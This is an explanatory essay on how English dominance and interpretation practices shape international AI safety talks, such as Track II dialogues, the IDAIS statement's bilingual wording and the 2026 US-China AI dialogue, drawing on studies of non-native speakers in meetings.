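# English dominance and interpretation in international AI safety talks

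## What are Track II talks on AI safety, and how do people without a common language hold one?

Track II talks are unofficial meetings at which experts from two or more countries discuss policy without representing their governments. Participants are mostly academics, former officials, retired officers and staff of think tanks or companies, and some have close links to those in power. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the name in 1981 to distinguish such meetings from Track I, the official talks between governments, but the practice is older. The National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that runs several Track II series today, has taken part in policy exchanges with China since 1972, according to *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report published by KPBS.

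AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from the misuse of artificial intelligence or from people losing control of it, is now a common subject of such talks. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, which counts 12 Track II series between China and the West. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, took part in several AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 alone.

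At these meetings, most participants from China have a different first language from most other participants, so someone has to decide beforehand whether everyone will speak one language (usually English) or use interpreters.

### What each kind of talk can produce

In Track I talks, officials speak for their governments under instructions and can make agreements that commit the state, such as joint statements, treaties and hotlines staffed at both ends. But a dispute over something else can stop the talks, and Kimmel gives two examples. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended a series of military and law-enforcement dialogues as well as talks on climate change. In 2023, during a dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, and the Chinese military did not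 connect the call.

Track 1.5 talks are semi-official. Serving officials meet outside experts in a personal capacity, so they can listen, explain how their ministry sees a problem and try out a position without being held to it. Nothing they agree on is binding. The line between Track 1.5 and Track II is not sharp, and organisers do not all use the labels in the same way.

Track II talks produce ideas and personal relationships. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep complete deniability. He adds that officials seldom have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each question.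 Sacks values the candour and not having to reach a consensus that would become public.

Some of these ideas do reach governments. Sarah Beran was the top China official on the US National Security Council after the 2022 break in military talks. In the KPBS report, she describes how her side used Track II meetings to float ideas about the form, level and topics of renewed military talks, then took those ideas into formal channels. In 2023 the two presidents agreed to restart the talks. Beran's account is good evidence because she was inside the government and could follow the ideas from the Track II meetings into the formal talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, makes a bigger claim. He says that years of quiet Track II discussion made possible the leaders' 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan took part in Track II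 talks on military AI himself, and we can't know what would have happened without them, so it seems safer to say that the talks helped.

People who have negotiated with China officially tend to expect less from an official AI dialogue than people in Track II talks do. Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official US-China dialogues, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety, about twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. The poll proves very little, since it covered only thirteen people, found through one man's contacts. Still, the gap is what one would expect if people agree more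 easily when agreement commits them to nothing.

Many Track II meetings run under the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they heard, but they may not reveal who said it, which organisation the speaker belongs to or who else attended. They may report that a participant doubted the value of a hotline, for example, but not that a particular professor did. If the professor spoke through an interpreter, the reported remark is based on the interpreter's wording, and outsiders cannot check that wording with the speaker because they do not know who it was.

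### The official US-China dialogue in 2026

The Biden administration held one official round of AI talks with China, in 2024. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with Edelman, calls it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. In May 2026, after two years without another round, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and announced that the official talks would resume.

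Official US-China talks on AI resumed within the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under that mechanism during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations in the United States, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. The same week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

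The White House calls its dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chinese accounts still used "artificial intelligence" in November.

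The incident channel is still mostly an intention. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, expected the November round to begin with an earlier step, a shared grading of risks. It argued that no later rule can rest on the term "major risk" unless both sides mean the same thing by it.

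Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of a summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). In the Chinese account of the meeting, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions.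 VOA pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contained this, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This is a different promise from keeping AI under human control, and without an agreed text outsiders cannot tell which one the presidents made.

The next official round was due within days of the summit. UDN reported on 21 November that the two sides had set it for the 27th, but it is the only source for that date. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion piece of 24 November, gave only the month. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

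### Interpretation and translation

Interpreters render speech into another language as the speaker talks or just after, while translators work with written text. People trained in one often do not practise the other. A translator can look up a term, ask the writer what a sentence meant and revise the next morning, but an interpreter has seconds and one attempt, and the listener usually cannot check the result.

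A bilingual meeting needs both translators, who prepare the agenda, the background papers and any joint statement, and interpreters, who carry the discussion. The Shenzhen meeting is a fair example of why the written part matters. If two governments publish a text in two languages, anyone who reads both can compare the versions and dispute the wording. After a spoken understanding, each side has only its own recollection, and participants who did not know the other language are recalling what an interpreter said.

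### One question, several arrangements

In a hypothetical Track II meeting, ten people from China meet ten from the United States and Europe. Anna, an American engineer, asks Professor Lin, who works at a laboratory in Beijing, what score on a test of bioweapons knowledge would make his laboratory hold back a new model. He says it would hold the model back at 20 per cent, unless outside reviewers had cleared it. The organisers could have set up the room in any of these ways.

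| Arrangement | Who sits where | Equipment | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared language | Participants anywhere | None | None |
| Consecutive interpretation | Interpreters at the table, beside the main speakers | Notepads; microphones in a large room | One or two interpreters, often one for each side |
| Simultaneous interpretation | Participants anywhere; interpreters in a soundproof booth with a view of the table | Booth and console, table microphones, a headset for each listener | Two or three interpreters for each booth, and a technician |
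| Whispered interpretation | Interpreter just behind one or two listeners | None, or a portable microphone and earpieces | One interpreter, or two for a long session |
| Each person speaks their own language | Participants anywhere | None | None |
| Relay interpretation | One booth for each listening language | As for simultaneous interpretation, with a sound link between booths | Two or three interpreters for each booth, and a technician |

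**One shared language.** Anna asks her question in English, as she would at home, and Lin hears her exact words and emphasis. He has to work out what she wants and compose an answer in English while nineteen people wait. If he can't think of the word "cleared", he may say "unless some outside people agree", and the others will remember that wording. No interpreter can distort his answer or help him with it.

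In consecutive interpretation, the interpreter waits for the speaker to pause before translating. Anna asks her question, and the interpreter repeats it in Chinese, which most of the Americans cannot follow. Lin answers in Chinese, perhaps for a minute or two, because he wants to explain his reasons. The interpreter takes notes as he talks, writing few whole words and mostly symbols for the structure of the argument, such as a number, a stop sign, or something for "unless". When he pauses, she gives the answer in English and in the first person ("we would hold it back"), as interpreters do in every mode. Anna can watch Lin's face while he speaks, but she learns what he said only afterward.

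The method takes up a lot of the meeting because everything is said twice. But if Lin understands some English, he hears the question twice and has more time to think, and anyone who knows both languages can catch a mistake on the spot. The speaker has to break an argument into pieces and resume it after each one is interpreted. In official talks, each delegation usually brings its own interpreter to put its words into the other side's language, so that each government trusts the person speaking for it.

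In **simultaneous interpretation**, Anna switches on her microphone before she speaks, because the interpreters in the booth hear only what the microphones pick up. Lin hears her question in Chinese through his headset a few seconds after she begins, a delay called the ear-voice span, and can start answering almost as soon as she finishes. In Chinese he would naturally put the condition first: "Unless outside reviewers have cleared it, at 20 per cent we hold it back." The interpreter can keep his order, or she can start speaking while she holds the condition in memory and listens for the main clause. Her colleague in the booth writes down "20%" for her. They swap every twenty or thirty minutes, since hardly anyone can do this well for longer, so Anna may hear the voice change partway through Lin's argument.

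Simultaneous interpretation keeps the discussion close to its normal pace, but some of the give and take is lost. When two people talk at once, the interpreter can render only one of them. People listening through headsets laugh at a joke later than those who heard it directly. Booth interpretation is also unavailable at dinner, where a good deal of Track II business happens.

**Whispered interpretation** is simultaneous interpretation without a booth, and it suits a meeting where only one or two people need help. The interpreter sits beside Lin and whispers Anna's question in Chinese as she asks it. This works in only one direction, because when Lin replies in Chinese, the interpreter has to switch to the consecutive method so that the whole table can hear. While whispering, she has to hear the speaker over the noise of the room and her own voice, and people sitting nearby have to put up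 with the sound.

**Each person speaks their own language.** Anna asks in English and Lin answers in Chinese, without waiting for an interpreter. Linguists call this receptive multilingualism. Both speak with their full vocabulary, and the effort shifts from the speaker to the listener. Everyone in the room must understand both languages, and an American who knows no Chinese misses half the meeting. In a partial version, only the Chinese participants need to understand both. They listen to the English directly and answer in Chinese, and interpreters translate only their answers.

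**Relay interpretation.** Suppose Claire, a French researcher at the same meeting, wants to listen in French. Few interpreters work directly from Chinese into French, so the organisers add a French booth whose interpreters know English but no Chinese. When Lin answers, the English interpreter turns his Chinese into English, and the French interpreter turns that English into French. Claire hears the answer after two delays. If the English interpreter drops the "unless", the French interpreter cannot restore it, and Claire will write in her notes that the laboratory stops every release at 20 per cent.

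## Which languages do AI safety talks use, and who chooses them?

The organisers of AI safety talks usually choose the language but seldom publish their choice. Anyone can look up where a meeting took place, what the participants recommended and often who signed, but it is harder to find out whether a professor from Beijing spoke Chinese or English.

One prominent series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior scientists from China and colleagues from North America and Europe. The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that helped to start the series, lists later meetings in Beijing in March 2024 and Venice that September in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement. CHAI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley,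 includes the statement in English and Chinese in its press release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

The National Committee on US-China Relations runs a Track II dialogue on the digital economy with a Chinese partner, the China-US Green Fund. Participants met for the eighth time in Beijing in October 2025. Their consensus agreement, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), sets out recommendations on AI, chips and wireless networks. A separate series deals with military AI. Two American participants, including Jack Shanahan, described it to DefenseScoop before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024 (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*).

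In the table, "not published" means that the organisers' or participants' account of the meeting does not mention the point. The UN is there for comparison, because its General Assembly has a public rule on languages.

| Talks | Working language | Interpretation | Language of the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Not published | Not published | English and Chinese (2023 statement) |
| National Committee dialogue on the digital economy | Not published | Not published | English (2025 agreement) |
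| US-China Track II talks on military AI | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| UN General Assembly, which set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 | Six official languages, including English and Chinese | Simultaneous, between all six, at formal meetings | All six (resolutions) |

The Oxford meeting probably ran in English, judging by who was there. The partner organisations were American and British, and only four of the nineteen signatories worked at institutions in China. But the organisers could have hired interpreters for those four, and the language of the Beijing meeting five months later is harder to guess. Publishing the meetings' working languages would not break the Chatham House Rule, since it would not reveal who said what.

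The UN rule covers formal meetings, but not the emails and shared documents in which scientists draft a report, probably mostly in English. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is also written in English and then translated by others, although China is among the governments that have named advisers to it. The network of national AI safety institutes formed in 2024 includes those of Japan, South Korea and France, but not China, and issues its joint statements in English. The Brookings-Tsinghua group has at least published parallel glossaries in English and Chinese, in which each side defines the same terms.

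### Why English?

In *Scientific Babel* (2015), the historian Michael Gordin describes a period around 1900 when English, French and German each accounted for a large share of scientific publications, and a serious chemist had to read all three.

German lost its place in science over the next few decades, mostly for political reasons. After the First World War, scientists from the victorious countries shut German and Austrian colleagues out of the new international scientific bodies, which worked in English and French. Many American states banned or restricted the teaching of German. The Supreme Court struck down such laws in 1923, but by then schools had cut back their German classes, and the next generation of American scientists read fewer foreign languages than their teachers had. In the 1930s the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists, and many of them rebuilt their careers in English.

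After 1945 the United States had the money and the laboratories, and foreign students went there. Russian was the only serious rival to English. Because few American scientists could read Soviet journals, American institutions paid to have whole journals translated. Scientists in other countries bought the translations too, so even Soviet science reached much of the world in English. According to Gordin, nothing about English itself made it especially fit for science.

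AI researchers inherited English as their working language. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes in its guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), that the large AI conferences all take place in English. A researcher in Hangzhou who wants a paper accepted at one of them writes it, answers the reviewers and presents it in English. By the time she is senior enough to be invited to a safety dialogue, she has probably been writing and presenting in English for years.

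English is also the easiest choice for an organiser, who then doesn't need to arrange interpreters or equipment. This argument gets stronger as the organiser invites more countries. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people from third countries, partly so that the Americans and Chinese are less likely to see the meeting as a contest between them. They also note that of the ten countries producing the most AI research, India is the only one besides the United States and China that is not a clear US ally. So the extra guests are likely to know English and unlikely to know Chinese. Inviting them is meant to make the meeting less of a contest, but it can leave the Chinese participants as the only people whose language nobody else speaks.

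The same guide recommends neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, so that no side has more symbolic control over the venue. Nobody seems to apply this principle to language. English is the home language of one of the two main parties, even when they meet in a neutral country.

### Who gets invited

Guest and colleagues suggest several ways to lower the language barrier. Organisers could choose invitees partly for particularly fluent English, though Guest and colleagues admit this might exclude some otherwise promising participants. Organisers could bring interpreters (the guide calls them translators), ideally ones who know machine learning as well as both languages. Experts could also write a glossary.

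The guide also describes the language barrier as fairly low, because AI experts in China often have good English. It cites one account of organising a workshop between Eastern and Western researchers, the language of the big conferences, and the general spread of English. This evidence is weak because people with poor English don't go to the conferences or workshops, so the attendees give the impression that nearly everyone copes. A footnote partly concedes this, saying that some talented people in the field probably lack advanced English and may miss such events as a result.

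This advice probably reflects what organisers already do. Fynn Heide, one of the three writers, was also the press contact for the first IDAIS meeting and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which now hosts the series. The guide and the Oxford statement came out on the same day, 31 October 2023. Still, the writers say they have limited experience of safety dialogues. They take most of their advice from Cold War conferences of nuclear scientists, handbooks on unofficial diplomacy and their own work on AI governance.

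The careers of the four signatories from Chinese institutions give a rough idea of whom an English-language meeting can attract. Andrew Yao spent decades at American universities before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Ya-Qin Zhang earned his doctorate in Washington and worked at Microsoft for many years before becoming president of Baidu. HongJiang Zhang earned his doctorate in Denmark, then worked for Hewlett-Packard in California and for Microsoft. Only Yi Zeng made his career mainly in China. This does not prove that anyone selected them for their English, since they are among the best-known AI scientists in China and leading scientists of their generation often trained abroad. But the other three gained both reputation and fluency from their years abroad, so an organiser looking for either will keep finding the same people.

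Other people who matter to AI safety in China may never have needed spoken English, such as an engineer who runs safety tests at a provincial laboratory, an official who drafts rules in a ministry, or a lawyer who advises on those rules. Guest and colleagues want participants who are well connected to the groups that the dialogue should influence. Some of the best-connected people in Beijing are likely to fail the fluency test, so an organiser who applies it strictly will get an easier conversation with people who have less access. Nobody knows how often this happens, because organisers do not publish lists of the people they decided not to invite.

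Visas, as well as language, limit who can take part. The National Committee's participants asked the United States to ease visa approvals for Chinese scholars attending conferences on chips and AI, so some people with excellent English are also kept out.

Talks between governments have less of this problem because the invited government normally picks its own delegation. The host therefore cannot screen anyone for fluency, and each side brings interpreters for whoever comes.

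### Whose draft becomes the text

At most meetings somebody brings a draft, or writes one on the second evening, and everyone else argues about it. Its words stay in unless a participant asks for a change and gives a reason. If the draft is in English, a fluent speaker can object to a shade of meaning at once, but a less fluent colleague may not notice it until the Chinese version appears. This is an inference from how drafting works, as no one has published observations of it at an AI safety talk.

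Readers can compare the finished English and Chinese texts of the IDAIS statement from Oxford. CHAI printed the English first and the Chinese below it, and marked neither as authoritative. Most sentences match well, but a few don't.

| English statement | Chinese statement | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that systems will not cross red lines | 必须向监管机构证明……以获得监管机构的批准 | must prove to regulators … in order to obtain the regulators' approval |
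| AI safety is "a global public good" | 全球的共同利益 | a common interest of the whole world |
| systems must be "demonstrably aligned" with their designer's intent | 明确地……相对齐 | clearly aligned |
| "information security and model safety" | 信息安全和模型安全 | the same word, 安全, for both "security" and "safety" |

The English and Chinese versions differ most in the sentence about regulators. In English, developers should convince the regulators, but in Chinese they must do so to obtain approval, which sounds like a permit. A Chinese official who reads only the Chinese could reasonably conclude that leading Western scientists had endorsed a licensing system, while an American who reads only the English would find a strong recommendation and might be surprised to hear that it was a demand for licences. The English phrase "to regulators' satisfaction" also suggests approval, though, so the Chinese may just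 make explicit what the drafters had in mind.

"Public good" is an economics term for something that everybody can use at once, such as a lighthouse, and that markets therefore tend to underfund. A "common interest" is something everybody wants. The Chinese text keeps the call for public and private investment but loses the economic reason for it. The organisers evidently cared about the English phrase, since they put it in the headline for the Venice meeting a year later.

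The Chinese text looks like a translation of an English draft. For example, the request for visibility into emerging risks follows the English construction so closely that the Chinese is awkward (提供……对新兴风险的可见性). This is an inference from style, and the signatories may have discussed both versions line by line.

The English text of the National Committee's agreement shows the language problem. Participants wrote that the two countries use the word "safety" differently, and that 安全, which can mean both safety and security, does not match American notions of "AI security". They recommended that the two governments jointly promote "AI safety red lines" but did not define which sense of safety they meant. They also recommended that both sides keep looking for common ground on the two concepts.

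Shanahan described a similar problem in the military talks to DefenseScoop. Around 2020 the two groups were trying to agree on definitions and on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Chinese participants defined lethal autonomous weapons differently, and for a while the two sides misunderstood each other. He says they grasped the differences only when both "really put things down in print". Where the Americans said "system", for example, the Chinese word might be translated back into English as "platform". Another American participant recalled a Chinese official proposing a 75 per cent safety level and asking whether that would mean one dead American. The American still does not know whether the official was joking, which would have been clearer in a written proposal.

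When two governments sign a treaty in two languages, Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes both texts equally authoritative unless the parties agree that one prevails. Readers presume that the terms mean the same in both texts. If the ordinary methods of interpretation don't resolve a difference, readers adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose. Some parties agree to use a text in a third language, often English, to settle disputes.

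Joint statements by political leaders are less clear about which language version counts, as the United States and China found when they opened diplomatic relations in 1979. In the English communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version uses 承认, which commonly means "recognise". American officials told the Senate that the English word counted for the United States, but people still argue over the wording more than forty years later.

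A Track II statement binds nobody, so a mismatch between its language versions creates no legal dispute. But the mismatch can mislead the officials the participants hope to reach, since each is likely to read the version in their own language.

### Why a fluent official may still speak Chinese

At talks in Alaska in March 2021, the senior Chinese diplomat Yang Jiechi answered the American secretary of state in Chinese for about 15 minutes before he let the interpreter begin. He joked in English that this would be a test for the interpreter. Yang had studied in England and served as ambassador in Washington, so he plainly could have made himself understood without speaking Chinese.

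Chinese officials who speak English have several good reasons to use Chinese in the talks. They speak for a state, and using the other side's language can look like a concession. Their instructions and approved phrases are in Chinese. Waiting for the interpreter also gives them time to think. If an answer goes badly, they can blame the interpretation, and nobody can hold them to an English word they chose in a hurry. Their words will also go on record at home exactly as they spoke them.

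In September 2026, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the American term "super intelligence". A spokesperson answered in one short sentence, which reached English readers in at least three versions. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), China "respects their choice of the term"; in Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, it "respects the phrase used by the US side"; and in NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, an Indian report, it "respects the US side's wording". Respecting a choice is a little warmer than respecting a wording, but all three versions are compatible with China continuing to say "artificial intelligence", which it did.

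Track II participants have fewer of these reasons, since they speak for themselves. But Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer links to their government, on average, than the Americans have to theirs, which they think may limit what the Chinese participants can say. A professor who knows officials will ask him about the meeting afterwards may prefer the approved Chinese phrases, even if his English is excellent.

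### One dialogue with two names

After the September summit, each government published an account in its own language, and the two accounts use different names for the official dialogue. The White House wrote "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list of eight outcomes, which Xinhua published on 26 September, uses the name 中美人工智能对话 (China-US artificial intelligence dialogue) in its seventh item.

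The rest of the two passages is very close. Both give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both promise a communication channel for incidents. Elsewhere, both accounts describe a relationship built on respect, fairness and reciprocity, in that order. Officials seem to have negotiated these sentences together and left each side to choose its own noun, though neither government has confirmed this. The accounts still differ on Iran. The White House account is that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, and the Chinese account is that it should keep its promise not to develop one.

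The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, "SI", but the Chinese list does not include this agreement. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the name, and NDTV Profit noted that China had not explicitly confirmed this. Trump told reporters that he prefers "SI" because "artificial means it's fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese foreign ministry said the parties could keep talking and seek consensus on the term as the technology develops, which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled.

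Chinese officials have not used a fixed name either. In May, spokesman Guo Jiakun announced a dialogue "between the two governments", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 28 September, after the summit, he called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. All the Chinese versions keep the term "artificial intelligence".

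The difference in wording could affect which incidents the channel covers. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. When the National Committee's participants wrote "artificial super intelligence" in October 2025, they meant something that AI was moving towards. In that sense, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover nothing until such a system exists, while a channel for 人工智能事件 (AI incidents) would already cover an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. Trump uses the term for all AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing today, but a lawyer who reads only the English text in five years may not know that.

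Each time an American official says "SI", the interpreter must now choose between 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, and 超级智能, "superintelligence". The first is the Chinese government's term but drops the word the Americans insisted on. The second is faithful to the American word but may suggest to Chinese listeners that the subject has changed. Interpreters should not have to make that decision alone, and the two delegations could settle it in five minutes before the meeting.

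### An agreement that nobody wrote down

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent reported a promise about military decisions. This promise raises a harder problem because neither side put it in a written statement, as VOA pointed out.

The wording has varied even in English. In a speech before the summit, Bessent talked of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In the Chinese account of the summit, Xi wanted AI under human control, and afterwards Bessent spoke of humans being involved in military decisions. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision, but it is debatable whether he commands or controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in VOA's report that without defined limits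 on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The two governments documented their 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons better. Each included the point in its own written account, so a reader of both languages could see that they had agreed on the same thing. For 2026, there is one American official's summary in English, and he presumably heard at least some of the remarks through an interpreter.

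Nothing suggests that an interpreter made a mistake. Bessent may have summarised loosely, or Xi may have repeated his general point about human control and the Americans taken it as a promise about the military. The two leaders may also have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, and the Chinese side may have preferred not to publish it. Comparing Bessent's words with a Chinese version of the statement might rule out one or two of these explanations.

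## What does uneven fluency in English do to a discussion?

In a meeting that runs in English without interpreters, participants with weaker English need more effort to follow the speaker and more time to compose a reply, so they can miss their chance to speak. When they do speak, they may say something simpler than what they think, and their colleagues may then underrate them. No one has published measurements of these effects at an AI safety talk, so the evidence comes from speech laboratories, a survey of scientists, experiments with students and studies of multinational firms.

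### One objection, step by step

Suppose Anna and Professor Lin meet again, this time speaking only English. Anna presents an evaluation, a test of whether an AI model has a dangerous ability. Her laboratory gave a model 200 questions that someone planning a biological attack would need answered. The model got 12 per cent right, and the laboratory judged it safe to release.

Lin sees a flaw in the method. In Chinese, he would explain that a low score shows only that the model failed when the testers asked in this way. An attacker might get the answers out by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on similar material. So the laboratory should do this fine-tuning itself and repeat the test. If the score jumps, the first score was not evidence that the model is safe.

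Anna ends her talk by saying, "We saw basically no uplift, even with scaffolding, so we're pretty comfortable shipping it." Lin has often read the words "uplift" (the extra help a model gives an attacker) and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model use tools), but here he has to pick them out of fast speech and judge how much doubt Anna means by "pretty comfortable".

Researchers can measure this kind of effort because people's pupils widen when they concentrate. Borghini and Hazan (2018), in *Listening Effort During Sentence Processing Is Increased for Non-native Listeners*, found that non-native listeners' pupils widened more than native listeners', even when both groups understood the same amount. A later experiment, *The impact of speech type on listening effort and intelligibility*, found that non-native listeners' pupils also responded about a second later. The delay is consistent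 with greater effort, though it doesn't prove that they understood the speech a second later. So Lin may follow every word and still have less attention left for finding the flaw. The experiments used short sentences, and a two-day meeting is presumably more tiring.

Next he has to get into the conversation. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the usual gap between one speaker and the next at about 0.2 seconds. Preparing to speak takes more than 0.6 seconds, and starting even a simple sentence that describes a picture takes about 1.5 seconds, according to *Breathing for answering*. People therefore have to predict the end of the other person's sentence and plan their reply while they are still listening, and listening and planning compete for the same mental resources.

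For the gap between speakers, 0.2 seconds is a fair rough guide, but the average depends on what researchers measure. Across ten languages, replies to yes-or-no questions came after 0.21 seconds on average, from under 0.01 seconds in Japanese to 0.47 in Danish, according to the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. A newer study of 24 languages, cited in the review *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of only 0.06 seconds. Many fast replies are just a "mm-hm" or begin with a filler word that gives the speaker time to think, according to *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences*. A careful objection to an evaluation method takes longer to prepare in any language.

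To make his point, Lin has to be ready to speak before the others are. While he is working out how to say "the first score is no evidence of safety" in English, an American asks how Anna's team chose the 200 questions. Someone else follows up, and the conversation moves on. To return to his point, Lin would now have to interrupt and explain why he is going back, which takes still more English. A chair who keeps a list of people waiting to speak can solve much of this problem, as long as Lin raises his hand before the subject changes.

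When Lin gets to speak, he says, "I think maybe this score is not reliable." The sentence is correct English and he believes it, but he has left out the reason, the remedy and the condition, which were the useful parts. Anna thinks he is worried about random error, so she replies that her team ran the test five times and got nearly the same score each time. Lin can try again while everyone waits, or he can nod. If he nods, the notes will show that somebody questioned the test's reliability and Anna answered him.

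Anna may also leave with the wrong idea of Professor Lin. His question about whether she ran the test more than once makes him sound new to evaluations, though his actual objection was probably the best one of the morning.

Lin might instead have softened his criticism out of courtesy to Anna, or because he had spoken to her laboratory's director at breakfast. None of the studies below measured how much of an argument people drop when they switch to a second language, though these omissions did the most damage in the example. Researchers could measure this by asking participants to write down their objections in their first language before a session, then comparing the notes with what they say.

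### The extra work, in hours

The best figures on the burden of working in English come from Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*. They surveyed 908 environmental scientists who had each published at least one first-author paper in English. Researchers from Britain and Nigeria, where English is an official language, were the comparison group. The others came from countries where average English proficiency is moderate (Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine) or low (Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal).

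Among scientists who had published only one paper in English, those from the moderate English proficiency group took about 47 per cent longer than native speakers to read a paper in English, and those from the low proficiency group took about 91 per cent longer. At the latter rate, a doctoral student could spend up to 19 extra working days a year reading. The gap shrank with experience, but it remained even for mid-career and senior researchers, especially in the low proficiency group.

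Writing follows a different pattern. Early-career researchers in the moderate group took 51 per cent longer to write in English, and those in the low group 30 per cent longer, but this gap disappeared among experienced researchers. Preparing a talk in English took the moderate group 94 per cent longer and the low group 38 per cent longer, and this gap did not shrink with seniority. Oddly, the moderate group needed more extra time for both tasks despite its better average English, so English proficiency cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps its members hold themselves to a higher standard, or scientists in different countries prepare talks differently.

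About 30 per cent of early-career scientists from Japan and Spain often or always skipped conferences in English because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks at them. Both are rich countries, so a lack of travel money probably doesn't explain this. More than 65 per cent of early-career researchers in the low-proficiency group often or always found it hard to explain their work confidently in English.

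The survey relied on participants' estimates of their own hours and of how long the same task would have taken in their first language. People who resent working in English may also have been more likely to answer. But the survey left out everyone who never managed to publish in English, so it may understate the burden on scientists as a whole. It also had no Chinese participants, and Chinese AI researchers may get more practice in English than ecologists in Nepal.

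### Who speaks, and who seems competent

*Talk and Let Talk* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment closest to a US-China meeting. The researchers formed 51 teams of graduate students at an American university, each with two Americans and two Chinese students who had lived in the United States for less than five years. Everyone first answered four logic problems alone. Then each team answered the same problems together, 24 teams around a table and 27 by text chat from separate rooms. Afterwards the students rated each other's English and ranked each other's ability at the task. The researchers could check these rankings against the individual scores.

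The Chinese students did as well as the Americans on the problems. In face-to-face teams, students whose teammates rated their English more highly took a larger share of the speaking turns. In the chat teams, this link was too weak to distinguish from chance. That makes sense, since nobody hears an accent in a chat, and two people can type at once without interrupting each other.

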